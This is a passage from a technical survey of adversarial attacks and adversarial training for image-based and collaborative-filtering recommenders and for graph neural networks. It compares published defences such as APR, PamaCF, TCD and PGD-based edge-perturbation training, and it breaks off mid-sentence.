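Robust image networks did not clearly make recommendations worse, although they usually classify clean photos less accurately. On Amazon Men, VBPR's recall in lists of 20 was 1.3% with the ordinary network, 1.9% with adversarial training and 2.4% with free adversarial training. AMR's recall fell slightly, from 3.3% to between 3.1% and 3.2%. VBPR's recall was again about 1.3% in the models retrained on altered photos, so its gain may be another chance result of training.

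Low sensitivity to an attack can also mean that a recommender barely uses the photos. Anelli and colleagues found that a factorisation machine, a more general model given the same features, was the least affected. Its recall was 0.27%, which is what random lists of 20 from 7,371 products would achieve.

Attentive collaborative filtering (ACF) was a more useful exception. Attacks on the ordinary network changed the number of attacked products in ACF's recommendation lists by less than 1% on average. ACF represents a user's taste using photos of items the user has already chosen, then compares this representation with the candidate product's ID embedding. Altering a product's photo therefore doesn't directly affect that product's score. However, this design also lacks VBPR's advantage for products that nobody has bought.

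### Attacks on the score

An attacker can manipulate recommendations without targeting class labels. *VENOMREC* (2026) describes two attacks by Liu and Larson that stay within an L∞ pixel budget. One raises a product's predicted score across all users, and the other pulls its features towards those of a product that the shop already shows widely. In *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2021), Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues estimated the gradients without knowing the model's parameters. Their attack worked even where photos had only a modest effect on the recommendations.

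*Denoise to Protect* (Merra, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) tested AMR against score attacks on a recommender that was already trained, which avoids the problem of retraining. With a one-step attack and a budget of 4/255, the target's average score rose less under AMR than under VBPR in only three of six tests. Scores can have different scales in the two models, so ranks give a fairer comparison. On two Amazon datasets, AMR reduced the attack's relative gain in top-50 appearances by 49% to 70%. On Pinterest, the gain was at least three times as large with AMR, though the attacks there were weak to begin with.

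Their own defence, the Adversarial Image Denoiser, cleans each photo before it reaches the image network. They trained it to restore the original features and, later in training, the original scores. On Amazon Men, the Liu and Larson attack raised the average score by 2.22 without a defence and by 0.56 with the denoiser. The denoiser reduced the increase in all six tests, but none used an adaptive attack, since the test photos came from the same batch of attacks as the training photos.

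### Photos and text together

Newer recommenders also use product descriptions, so sellers can change the text as well as the images. UAT-MC, the method in *Band Together*, perturbs both image and text features. It treats every item as a possible target because the operator cannot know which product a seller will promote.

Some users respond mainly to a product's appearance and others mainly to its description, so image and text perturbations chosen separately may appeal to different users and work poorly together. UAT-MC therefore also adds a term to the attacker's objective that aligns the image and text gradients.

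In the main test, the attacker promoted 100 unpopular products, one at a time, using ten steps of PGD. Each perturbation could be up to 10% of the length of the original feature vector. The table shows the average share of users who had the promoted product in their top 50, and the change in recall without an attack. MMGCN is a graph-based recommender.

| Amazon category and recommender | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, PGD | UAT-MC, PGD | Change in recall with UAT-MC |
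|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.67% | 4.14% | 1.54% | −5% |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.62% | 3.42% | 0.52% | −17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.03% | 7.28% | 0.03% | −13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.02% | 0.58% | 0.04% | −18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.04% | 1.44% | 0.04% | −13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.01% | 9.13% | 0.03% | −8% |

The protection is strong, but it reduces accuracy, which did not happen in the original AMR tests. In those tests, Tang and colleagues chose ε and λ for the best rankings on clean data. In *Band Together*, the settings that gave better recommendations usually made the model easier to attack, so the settings that produce AMR's gain in accuracy may differ from those that produce UAT-MC's resistance to attack.

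UAT-MC's test still perturbed features rather than the underlying photos or words. A seller can also change the cover's font or add a keyword to the title, and these edits can move the features more than a small distance from the originals. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) therefore trains on edits a seller could make. Every three passes through the data, the program picks the version of a product that scores highest with a group of users, and the model trains on that version.

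This method and UAT-MC both reduced the attack's gain from 29.2 to about 16 points, and each lowered NDCG@10 by 13% to 14%. When the attacker used keywords and fonts absent from training, this method reduced the gain from 18.5 to 10.0 points, while AMR and UAT-MC did not reduce it.

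## Adversarial training against fake users

A seller who cannot access a recommender's embeddings can still open fake accounts, whose purchases, clicks and ratings become training data for the next version of the model. This is the usual poisoning attack on recommenders, and researchers disagree about whether adversarial training on embeddings protects against it. In one set of tests on matrix factorisation, APR reduced the exposure of the promoted items in seven of eleven cases and increased it in the other four. Another group found almost no protection.

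### How fake accounts promote an item

Users were manipulating recommender systems before adversarial training existed. In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a 2002 complaint to Amazon that an unrelated book was recommended beside a Christian classic. Amazon found that users had deceived the system.

In the usual threat model, the attacker can add users to the training data but cannot change the model or the records of genuine users. The attacker often knows part of the data, because some platforms publish theirs, but not the model's parameters. A budget limits how many fake accounts the attacker can add and how many items each one can interact with, because accounts cost money and unusual ones are more likely to be noticed.

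Suppose a fake user records visits to a popular restaurant and to the café that the attacker wants to promote. Training pulls the fake user's embedding towards those of both places, which also draws the two places' embeddings closer together. The model then scores the café higher for genuine users who like the restaurant, although only the fake account connects the two places.

Researchers measure the damage by the target hit ratio, which is the share of genuine users who have the promoted item in their recommendation list, excluding users who had already chosen it.

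### From altered data to shifted embeddings

Matrix factorisation ranks items by their embeddings alone, so fake accounts can affect genuine users only by changing the embeddings that training produces. This is the argument for using APR as a defence. If an attack moves every embedding by less than ε, and no move of that size would change the rankings much, the attack has little effect.

In practice, nothing keeps the shift below ε. Poisoning also happens earlier than the attack in the min-max problem, because the fake users are added before the operator trains the model, not after its parameters are fixed. APR therefore optimises the embeddings for stability around a solution the attacker has already influenced. Its loss includes the fake users' comparisons, so training reinforces their pretended liking for the target along with real users' preferences.

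In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021) similarly object that small parameter perturbations do not match how poisoning works, and that training with them does badly on models that are very good at fitting their training data.

### A recommender with one item

Zhang and colleagues, who had also compared APR with SharpCF, tried to give the defence a firmer theoretical basis by analysing a recommender with a single item, which each of n users rates +1 or −1 at random. A user with rating r starts with an embedding u drawn from a normal distribution centred on rū, where ū is a fixed vector, with the same noise s in every coordinate. The item's embedding v starts as the average of ru over all users. The system predicts the sign of u · v, and training lowers the loss −Σ r(u · v).

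The average that forms v includes the fake users' embeddings. The model has only one item, so fake users cannot choose which items to interact with. Instead, the attacker sets their embeddings directly, with each coordinate at most α in absolute value.

Their first theorem is the result mentioned earlier, that an adversarial pass leaves a lower probability of a wrong prediction than one more ordinary pass does. It holds provided that

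ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖)/(ηλ), and ‖ū‖ is much larger than s.

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight of the adversarial loss. The second theorem gives the same result for genuine users when the data contain fake users. Two more theorems put upper and lower bounds on how much each further adversarial pass reduces the error, with clean and poisoned data. All these bounds rise with ε as long as ε stays under the limit.

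The limit on ε is very loose. With η = 0.01, λ = 1 and embeddings of length 1, it allows perturbations of length up to 100, but He et al. found that APR's rankings became much worse once ε exceeded 1.

The error in these theorems is also an odd measure of either quality or security. It is the error on a rating that training has already used to adjust the user's embedding, while a recommender has to predict choices it has not seen. The theorems also cover only one item, so there is no ranking in which a promoted item could displace another.

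### What the second loss term contributes

The proof makes it possible to see how much of the advantage comes from the longer steps that APR's second loss brings. An ordinary pass changes the user's embedding to

u + ηrv,

and an adversarial pass changes it to

(1 − ηλε/‖u‖)u + (1 + λ)ηrv.

In the second expression, the push in the right direction is 1 + λ times as strong as in the first, and the perturbation only shortens the old embedding slightly, much as an ordinary penalty on large parameters would.

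In this example, the user embedding u and the item embedding v both have length 1, with η = 0.01, λ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The user's score is r(u · v), which is negative when the prediction is wrong. An ordinary pass corrects every user whose score was above −0.0100. An ordinary pass at twice the learning rate corrects those above −0.0200, and the adversarial pass corrects those above −0.0201, so nearly all of the adversarial pass's gain comes from its longer step. The perturbation matters more when the user embedding is very short. At length 0.05, the adversarial threshold would be −0.0222.

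A larger step always helps in this system, because the loss never levels off and every update moves towards the correct rating. In a real recommender, the BPR gradient shrinks as the model fits a comparison between items, and fitting the recorded data faster can lead to overfitting.

The natural control is ordinary training at a learning rate of (1 + λ)η. The experiments do not include it, because Zhang and colleagues chose learning rates from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and with λ = 1 the doubled rate falls between these options. Some optimisers, such as Adam, rescale the gradients, which would cancel most of a constant factor. If APR still gave a real gain with such an optimiser, these theorems would explain little of it.

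### Perturbations fitted to each user

The limit in the theorems depends on the length of the user's embedding, which is why Zhang and colleagues allow larger perturbations for longer embeddings. Their method, PamaCF (Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering), gives each user the limit

ε_u = ρ · σ( (‖u‖ − m)/m ),

where m is the mean length of all user embeddings, ρ is a constant and σ is the same S-shaped function as in BPR. A user with an embedding of average length gets a limit of 0.50ρ. At twice the average length the limit is 0.73ρ, and at half the average it is 0.38ρ. The two items in the comparison move by the same distance as the user.

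This only partly corrects the disproportionate effect of a fixed ε on short embeddings. Relative to its own length, the embedding at half the average length still moves about twice as far as the one at twice the average, compared with four times as far under APR.

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also tried another way of choosing the limits. At ten points during training, they checked which Gowalla users had a promoted item in their top 50. Most users never did, and almost none did at all ten points. Users with a low loss, meaning the model fitted their own choices closely, were more likely to be affected.

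They explain this by a chain of links in which the genuine user shares an item with the fake account, and the fake account is linked to the target. A model that fits someone's history closely also picks up this false connection. In one example, the cosine similarity between user and target was 0.76 for a well-fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one. Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), is therefore designed to use larger perturbations for users with a low loss. They expect this to protect those users and correct any overfitting.

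The paper's printed formula does the reverse. It sets the limit at ρ · σ( m/(L − m) ), where L is the user's loss and m is now the mean loss. A user with half the mean loss gets a limit of 0.12ρ, and a user with twice the mean loss gets 0.73ρ. Unless the program used in the experiments differs from the formula, VAT's results do not support the explanation given for them.

### Results against fake users

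Both methods were tested in the same way on Gowalla, Yelp2018 and MIND, a dataset of news-reading records. The fake accounts amounted to 1% of users and promoted five items that had not appeared in any user's top 50. The fake users also interacted with other items, which the random attack picked at random, the bandwagon attack picked from popular items, and the DP and Rev attacks picked by optimisation. None of the attackers could see the model's design or parameters.

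The table gives the target hit ratio, in per cent, for matrix factorisation with lists of 50. GraphRfi looks for fake users and reduces their influence. The Rev attack needed too much memory to run on MIND.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF | GraphRfi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 | 0.154 |
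| Gowalla, DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.174 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.206 |
| Yelp2018, random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| Yelp2018, bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| Yelp2018, DP | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.200 |
| Yelp2018, Rev | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| MIND, random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
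| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.189 |
| MIND, DP | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.020 |

APR reduced the effect of the DP attack on Gowalla by more than four fifths, but under the random attack the promoted items reached more users with APR than without it. That increase is uncertain because it was smaller than APR's standard deviation over five runs, which was 0.091. PamaCF had the lowest figure in every row, tied with VAT in one, and was on average a little over a third below the next best.

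These attacks were weak even without a defence. This version of Gowalla has 40,981 items, so an average item appears in about 0.12% of lists of 50. Against the undefended model, the random attack raised its targets from no exposure to roughly that level, or about 44 of 29,858 users. With PamaCF, it was about 21 users. Because PamaCF was halving such a small effect, it is unclear whether it would work against an attack that reaches most users.

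The results also depended on the recommender. LightGCN blends each user's embedding with those of the items the user has chosen and of other users who chose them. With LightGCN, APR lowered the target hit ratio under all four attacks on Gowalla. With the neural recommender NeuMF, APR lowered the ratio from 0.404% to 0.094% under the random attack but raised it from 0.210% to 0.426% under the Rev attack. PamaCF lowered the ratio under all four attacks with both recommenders.

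With matrix factorisation, none of the adversarial methods made ordinary recommendations worse, but with LightGCN on Gowalla, APR lowered recall by 0.2 to 0.3 points under the bandwagon and Rev attacks. On clean Gowalla data, recall in lists of 20 rose from 11.35% for plain matrix factorisation to 13.06% with APR, 13.42% with VAT and 13.48% with PamaCF. The random attack lowered the undefended model's recall only from 11.35% to 11.31%. A promotion attack can thus succeed without noticeably raising the overall error on genuine preferences, which is the kind of error the theorems are about.

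The undefended model's NDCG on Gowalla was 7.2% on clean data but 8.2% after the DP or Rev attack added fake users. Fake users are unlikely to improve a recommender by a seventh, which suggests that the undefended model was not as good as it could have been. Part of the advantage of adversarial training on clean data may therefore reflect how the undefended model was trained.

### Simulated fake users

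If embedding perturbations are a poor imitation of poisoning, a defender could train against simulated fake users instead. Doing this faithfully would take a lot of computation, because to find the worst set of fake users, the defender would have to retrain the recommender for every set considered and repeat the search each time the defence changed.

Wu and colleagues avoid this in adversarial poisoning training (APT). They estimate how each possible fake user would affect the training loss, then add fake users chosen to lower the loss on the existing data. The inner problem is therefore a minimisation, so APT looks like a poisoning attack but contains no adversary. It is closer to adding helpful training data, which also makes image classifiers more robust.

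Wu and colleagues prove that APT can raise an upper bound on robustness to poisoning. A higher upper bound allows a more robust model but does not guarantee one, so the case for the method depends mainly on tests. They report that it protected clearly better than earlier defences against five attacks and also improved ordinary recommendations in most cases. The four datasets were FilmTrust, two collections of MovieLens ratings and Yelp, according to the code published with *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021).

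### A test with stronger attacks

Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD), a later defence by Wang and three of the same researchers, also adds data. It trains three recommenders side by side. When two of them predict the same rating for a user and an item, that rating becomes an extra training example for the third. The added ratings dilute the influence of the fake ones.

Wang and colleagues compared TCD with adversarial training that perturbs the parameters of a matrix factorisation model. Fake users made up 3% of the total, and the attacker knew 40% of the data. The table shows the target hit ratio, in per cent, for unpopular films on MovieLens 1M in lists of 50 recommendations. AUSH generates realistic profiles with a neural network, DL optimises fake users one at a time, and CoAttack optimises them all together. GCoAttack also optimises them together, but against a system that is already running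 TCD.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | TCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| AUSH | 98.1 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| DL | 97.4 | 97.3 | 14.4 |
| CoAttack | 99.0 | 99.3 | 80.5 |
| GCoAttack | 99.8 | 99.7 | 86.4 |

Adversarial training made almost no difference except against the random attack. It also made recommendations worse. Under three of the eight attacks tested, it roughly halved the hit ratio for films users had really chosen. For example, the ratio fell from 8.4% to 4.4% under an attack that gives each item ratings close to its usual ones.

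The tests differ in almost every respect from those on Gowalla and Yelp2018, whose results these seem to contradict. Zhang and colleagues tried perturbations from 0.1 to 1, while Wang and colleagues kept them to at most 0.03 to limit the loss of recommendation quality. Their models predicted star ratings instead of ranking pairs of items. Their catalogue was about a tenth the size of Gowalla's, and the attacks put their target items in nearly every user's list. A perturbation of 0.03 may be too small to give any protection. Even so, the results show that APR, which usually improves recommendation quality, does not do so for every recommender.

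The last row also comes from a rare adaptive test, though of TCD rather than adversarial training. On MovieLens 1M, TCD failed against both the attack designed against it and CoAttack. On the smaller MovieLens 100K, it held the same adaptive attack to 0.7%. Researchers often test recommender defences on small datasets, and these results show that such tests can be misleading about larger ones.

### Finding the fake accounts

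Operators can also try to detect fake users and remove them or give them less weight. This deals with the cause directly, but operators need some idea of what fake users look like. Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors in their comparison on examples of the random attack. One of these, GraphRfi, never reduced exposure by more than about a fifth in the eleven matrix factorisation tests, and it raised exposure in three of them. It also lowered recall on clean Gowalla data from 11.35% to 10.43%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to genuine users being mistaken for fake ones.

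A detector based on a language model did better on MIND, where it could use information about the articles. It reduced the bandwagon attack from 0.169% to 0.083%, but APR and PamaCF reduced it further, to 0.068% and 0.016%. The detector comes from LoRec, which *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a method that asks a language model how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training.

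Detectors can fail against attacks stronger than those they were trained on. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, designed a poisoning attack that GraphRfi did not withstand. They attribute the failure to GraphRfi's need for correct labels of which users are genuine and which are fake. Operators rarely have such labels, and any fake account they miss is treated as genuine. They report that their own detector, which allows for uncertain labels, outperformed the other defences they tried.

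Adversarial training needs no labels and no description of the attack, which is its main practical advantage here. It could be combined with filtering out fake users, since removing some of them would leave APR with a smaller shift to withstand.

### Adaptive and newer attacks

There is little evidence that adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested VAT against a version of the DP attack adapted to the defence. On Gowalla, the target hit ratio was 0.033%, against 0.028% for the ordinary DP attack and 0.201% with no defence. The ratio was slightly higher under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one, though the difference is within the variation between runs. The paper nevertheless describes VAT as performing better under the adaptive attack.

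DP was also the attack that plain APR had already handled best on Gowalla. Zhang and colleagues did not adapt Rev, the strongest attack there, because they considered it too closely tied to the loss function. They tested PamaCF against the same four attacks without adapting any of them.

Newer attacks need fewer fake accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *IndirectAD* that an attacker can promote an item with fake accounts equal to 0.05% of users, whereas earlier work had suggested about 1% was necessary. On a dataset the size of Gowalla, that is about 15 accounts instead of 300. Their attack ties the target item to a second item that is easier to recommend. With fake accounts at 0.1% of users on Amazon book data, the target appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of users, while the closest comparable attack reached nobody.

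They ran it on three standard recommenders and against simple statistical detectors, so it is unclear how APR or PamaCF would perform. They also note that using few accounts does not by itself get an attacker past a platform's other checks, such as bot detection.

The tests above average over all users, so a low target hit ratio could hide a high one in a small group. In *Spattack*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) promote items only to a chosen group, such as health supplements to older people. They attack federated recommenders, which train on users' own devices and collect gradients instead of purchase records. The attacker uploads false gradients, so the threat is different from fake purchases. They report that the attack withstands common defences even when only 0.1% of users are malicious.

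The published results for APR, VAT and PamaCF come from models that look up a learned embedding for each user and item. Recommenders built on language models may have no such embedding to perturb, so these defences may not transfer to them directly. Many of these recommenders take item titles and descriptions as input, so an attacker can target them by changing an item's text, without opening any accounts. *GuardAgent* (2026) notes that most existing defences suit conventional recommenders or those that use images, and proposes a detector for manipulated text instead of adversarial training. Poisoning also threatens the newer systems, and *AlignPoison* (2026) presents a targeted attack on recommenders that generate their suggestions.

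## Projected gradient descent on the edges of a graph

An attacker can add or delete links in a citation or social network, much as fake accounts add false links between users and items in a recommender. A graph neural network then classifies the nodes using the altered links. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) to make such changes and trained networks to resist them. The training lowered the error rate under attack, but a network trained against changes to up to 5% of the edges had almost no protection when the attacker could change 10%.

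### Node classification with a graph convolutional network

Xu and colleagues worked with the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Researchers often test it on Cora, a collection of 2,708 research papers with 5,429 citation links. The network receives the links and a list of which of 1,433 words each paper contains, but it receives topic labels for only 140 papers, 20 for each of seven topics. It has to predict the topics of the others.

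Each layer of a GCN calculates

H_next = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W ).

The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links each node to itself, so that it keeps some of its own information. The diagonal matrix D holds each node's number of links, including the one to itself. H has one row of numbers per node. In the first layer, these numbers are the node's features. W contains the weights that training adjusts, and σ is usually a ReLU.

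A layer replaces each node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own numbers and its neighbours', then multiplies the result by W. In node i's sum, node j's numbers have weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a node's number of links. Kipf and Welling computed class probabilities from the output of two layers, so each prediction depends on nodes up to two links away.

Suppose four papers contain the following numbers of biology and physics words: (1, 1) for paper 1, (1, 0) for papers 2 and 3, and (0, 4) for paper 4. Paper 2 has links to papers 1 and 3, and paper 4 has no links. To keep the example simple, W leaves all numbers unchanged and the larger final number decides the topic. An attacker then adds a link between papers 2 and 4:

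| | Paper 1 after one layer | Paper 2 after one layer | Paper 1 after two layers | Predicted topic of paper 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | (0.91, 0.50) | (1.15, 0.41) | (0.92, 0.42) | Biology |
| With a link from 2 to 4 | (0.85, 0.50) | (0.96, 1.77) | (0.77, 0.88) | Physics |

The first layer carries the physics words from paper 4 to paper 2, and the second carries them to paper 1. The prediction for paper 1 changes even though the attacker altered neither its words nor its links.

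### The first attacks on graph networks

In 2018 two groups showed that attackers could exploit this. Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack, which attacks one node at a time. It replaces the GCN with a simplified version without ReLU, calculates how much each possible change would hurt the prediction, makes the most damaging one, and repeats. They considered gradient methods a poor fit for graphs, whose edges are either present or absent.

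In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), Dai, Li and colleagues let the attacker delete a single edge within two links of the target. On Cora, random deletions lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 78.5%, while deleting the edge with the largest gradient lowered it to 71.3%. Trying each allowed deletion in turn lowered it to 70.7%, so the gradient was a good guide for a single deletion.

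Dai and colleagues also tried deleting random edges during training, a defence that requires little computation. It raised accuracy by only 1.2 points under the gradient attack, to 72.5%, and by 0.7 points on the original graph. Training image classifiers with random noise instead of adversarial examples had been similarly ineffective.

An attacker with a larger budget cannot try every option. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, each of which the attacker could link or unlink. A budget equal to 5% of the existing edges allows 271 changes, and there are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ ways to choose 271 pairs.

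### From whole edges to fractions

Xu and colleagues give every pair of nodes a variable s, which is 1 if the attacker changes the pair and 0 otherwise. Changing a pair means adding an edge if there is none and deleting it if there is one. In matrix form, the altered graph is

A′ = A + C ∘ S,

where S contains the variables and ∘ multiplies matching entries. C has +1 for each pair without an edge, −1 for each pair with one, and 0 on the diagonal. The sum of all the variables, counting each pair once, must not exceed the budget ε.

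They then relax the problem by letting each s take any value between 0 and 1. In the four-paper example, s = 0.5 puts half a link between papers 2 and 4, and the final numbers for paper 1 become (0.83, 0.72). No real citation network contains half a link, but the GCN formula still gives an answer that changes smoothly with s, so the attacker can calculate a gradient.

Each step of the attack is

sₜ = Π( sₜ₋₁ + η ∇L ),

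where L is the attacker's objective, η is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. In one version of the attack, L is the cross-entropy summed over the nodes. Another version uses the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct one, and stops rewarding the attacker once that margin is large enough. The L∞ attack on images uses only the sign of the gradient, but this one uses its size too, so pairs that matter more move faster. Xu and colleagues ran 200 steps.

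### Projecting onto the budget

For images with an L∞ budget, the projection can treat each pixel separately. On a graph, all node pairs share one budget, so raising one value may force others down.

The projection first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total of the clipped values is within the budget, the projection is complete. Otherwise, it subtracts the same number μ from each unclipped value and clips again, with μ set so that the new total equals the budget. Xu and colleagues proved that this gives the nearest allowed point.

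Suppose a gradient step produces the values (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) and the attacker may change one edge. The values total 1.8, which is above the limit of 1. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives (0.6, 0.4, −0.1), and clipping the negative value to 0 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), which totals 1.

A program can find μ by repeatedly halving a range that contains it. Starting with the range from 0 to 0.9, it tries 0.45, which is too large because it leaves a total of 0.70. It then tries 0.225, which is too small because it leaves 1.15, and then 0.3375, which leaves 0.925. The guesses approach 0.3. Each guess requires one pass over the values, so the projection adds little to the attack's running time.

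### Sampling whole edges

After the last step, the attack must turn the fractions back into a real graph. It treats each value as the probability of changing that pair and samples each pair independently. With (0.6, 0.4, 0), a draw changes only the first pair with probability 0.36, only the second with probability 0.16, neither with probability 0.24, and both with probability 0.24. Changing both would exceed the budget of one change.

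Xu and colleagues make 20 draws, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the one that causes the most errors. The projection keeps the number of changes within the budget only on average, so a sizeable share of the draws may be discarded.

The table compares the result with those of other attacks when each changes 5% of edges and the network's weights stay fixed. DICE deletes edges within a class and adds edges between classes. Meta-Self, an attack from 2019, accounts for the network being retrained on the altered graph. The greedy attack is a version of Meta-Self that doesn't account for retraining.

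| Attack | Error on Cora | Error on Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD on the margin | 27.8% | 37.1% |

PGD on fractional edges found more damaging changes than the methods that chose whole edges one by one, contrary to what Zügner and colleagues had expected of gradient methods.

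Xu and colleagues also built a poisoning version, which alternates between changing the edges and retraining the network. After retraining, the error rate on Cora was 30.8%, compared with 29.6% for Meta-Self, and the two attacks had almost the same effect on Citeseer. They caution that their retraining may have left the network with poor weights, which would exaggerate the damage.

### The min-max training loop

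The defence solves

min over W of max over s of Σ L(W, s),

where the sum runs over the nodes and s stays within the budget. For images, the maximum was inside the average. A graph has a single perturbation that affects many nodes at once, so here the maximum is outside the sum. The attacker has to decide which nodes are worth the edges.

Training repeats these steps:

1. With the weights fixed, take 20 PGD steps on the edge variables, projecting after each one.
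2. Calculate the cross-entropy loss on the graph with these fractional changes.
3. Move the weights one small step to reduce that loss.
4. Keep the edge variables as the starting point for the next round.

Xu and colleagues took the min-max form, the cross-entropy loss and the use of several attack steps from Mądry and colleagues. They also doubled the hidden layer from 16 to 32 units, following the finding that robust classifiers need more capacity. But their training loop does not restart the attack at random each round. It also has no sampling step, so the network trains on graphs with fractional edges, although the attacks it is later tested on use whole edges.

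The loop ran for 1,000 rounds, whereas ordinary training needed about 200. Each round needs 21 gradient calculations, so the loop takes roughly 105 times as many in total as ordinary training. Cora is small enough for this to be practical.

### Results on Cora and Citeseer

Adversarial training with a budget of 5% reduced the error under a 5% attack from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer. Error on the original graphs hardly changed, going from 18.2% to 18.1% on Cora and from 28.9% to 28.7% on Citeseer. On Cora, the attack therefore added 3.9 points of error to the trained network, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary one.

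Xu and colleagues then varied both budgets on Cora. The table gives the error rate under PGD on cross-entropy:

| Training | No attack | 5% of edges changed | 10% changed | 15% changed | 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.1% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| Budget of 5% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| Budget of 10% | 19.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 36.3% |
| Budget of 15% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 36.3% |
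| Budget of 20% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 33.5% |

Under a 10% attack, the network trained at 5% lost almost all of its advantage, with an error of 32.1% compared with 32.7% for the ordinary network. But the networks trained at 10% and 15% each kept a little over half of their advantage at the next larger budget.

Training with a large budget is also a risky default. Compared with the ordinary network, the one trained at 20% had an error rate 3.2 points higher on the original graph and only 1.4 points lower under a 5% attack. The network trained with the same budget as the attack did best in each case, but a defender would have to guess the attacker's budget. Xu and colleagues recommend 10% as a compromise.

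They do not report how an ordinary network with 32 hidden units performs under attack, so the effect of the extra width is unknown. More seriously, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) later found in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that these gains came mostly from self-training, in which a network learns from the labels another network predicts for the unlabelled nodes.

### What relaxation and sampling cost in certainty

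When PGD attacks an image, each result is an allowed image, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst case. On a graph, PGD can produce fractional edge changes, such as 0.6 of one and 0.4 of another. The result is not an allowed graph, and its loss may be higher than any real attack can achieve. Its loss may also be lower than that of the worst real attack, because PGD can stop at a local maximum. Only the sampled graph, which has whole edge changes, gives a lower bound. The training loop never samples, so the loss it reduces is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real worst case.

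The gradient can also mislead an attacker about the effect of changing a whole edge. Suppose that making a fraction s of a change alters the loss by −0.2s + 0.5s². The slope at s = 0 is negative, so a gradient step leaves the edge alone, although making the whole change would raise the loss by 0.3. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found such cases in real networks. They also found pairs of edge changes that lower the loss individually but raise it together, which a gradient cannot reveal because it measures the effect of each change separately.

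Their attack, EvA, doesn't use fractions. It starts with many random sets of edge changes, keeps the sets that cause the most errors, combines them, makes random alterations and repeats. It reduced accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, and also did more damage to an adversarially trained GCN. For attacks on single nodes, the gradient method was better with one change, but EvA was better with two or more. With up to ten changes per node on the citation network Cora-ML, the gradient method failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

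The choice of loss causes a further difficulty. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), an attack on cross-entropy used much of its budget on nodes that the network already misclassified. In a two-class problem, lowering the correct class's probability from 0.10 to 0.01 on one node adds 2.3 to the loss but causes no new error, while lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 on another adds only 0.2 but causes one. This matters less for images because each image has its own budget.

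Geisler and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which flattens out when the margin is large in either direction. With this loss, the attacker gains about 0.02 from the useless change above and 0.40 from the useful one. Better losses could double the strength of an attack. Xu and colleagues measured the 22.0% with cross-entropy, so a stronger attack might well have caused more errors.

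Exact methods can remove the uncertainty, but only on a small scale. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) describes a program that checks whether any allowed set of edge additions and deletions can change a node's predicted class. It runs a solver separately for each node, with a time limit of 300 seconds. Such checks are far too slow to run inside a training loop.

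### Larger graphs

Xu and colleagues' attack needs a variable for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. The adjacency matrix of PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, takes 1.56 gigabytes when stored in full, and an attack needs around 20. The matrix alone takes 115 gigabytes for a network of 169,000 papers and 24 terabytes for a graph of 2.4 million products. *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training* (2020) therefore proposed going back to greedy search for adversarial training on graphs.

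Geisler and colleagues kept the relaxation but considered only a small part of the matrix at a time. Their attack, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), works as follows:

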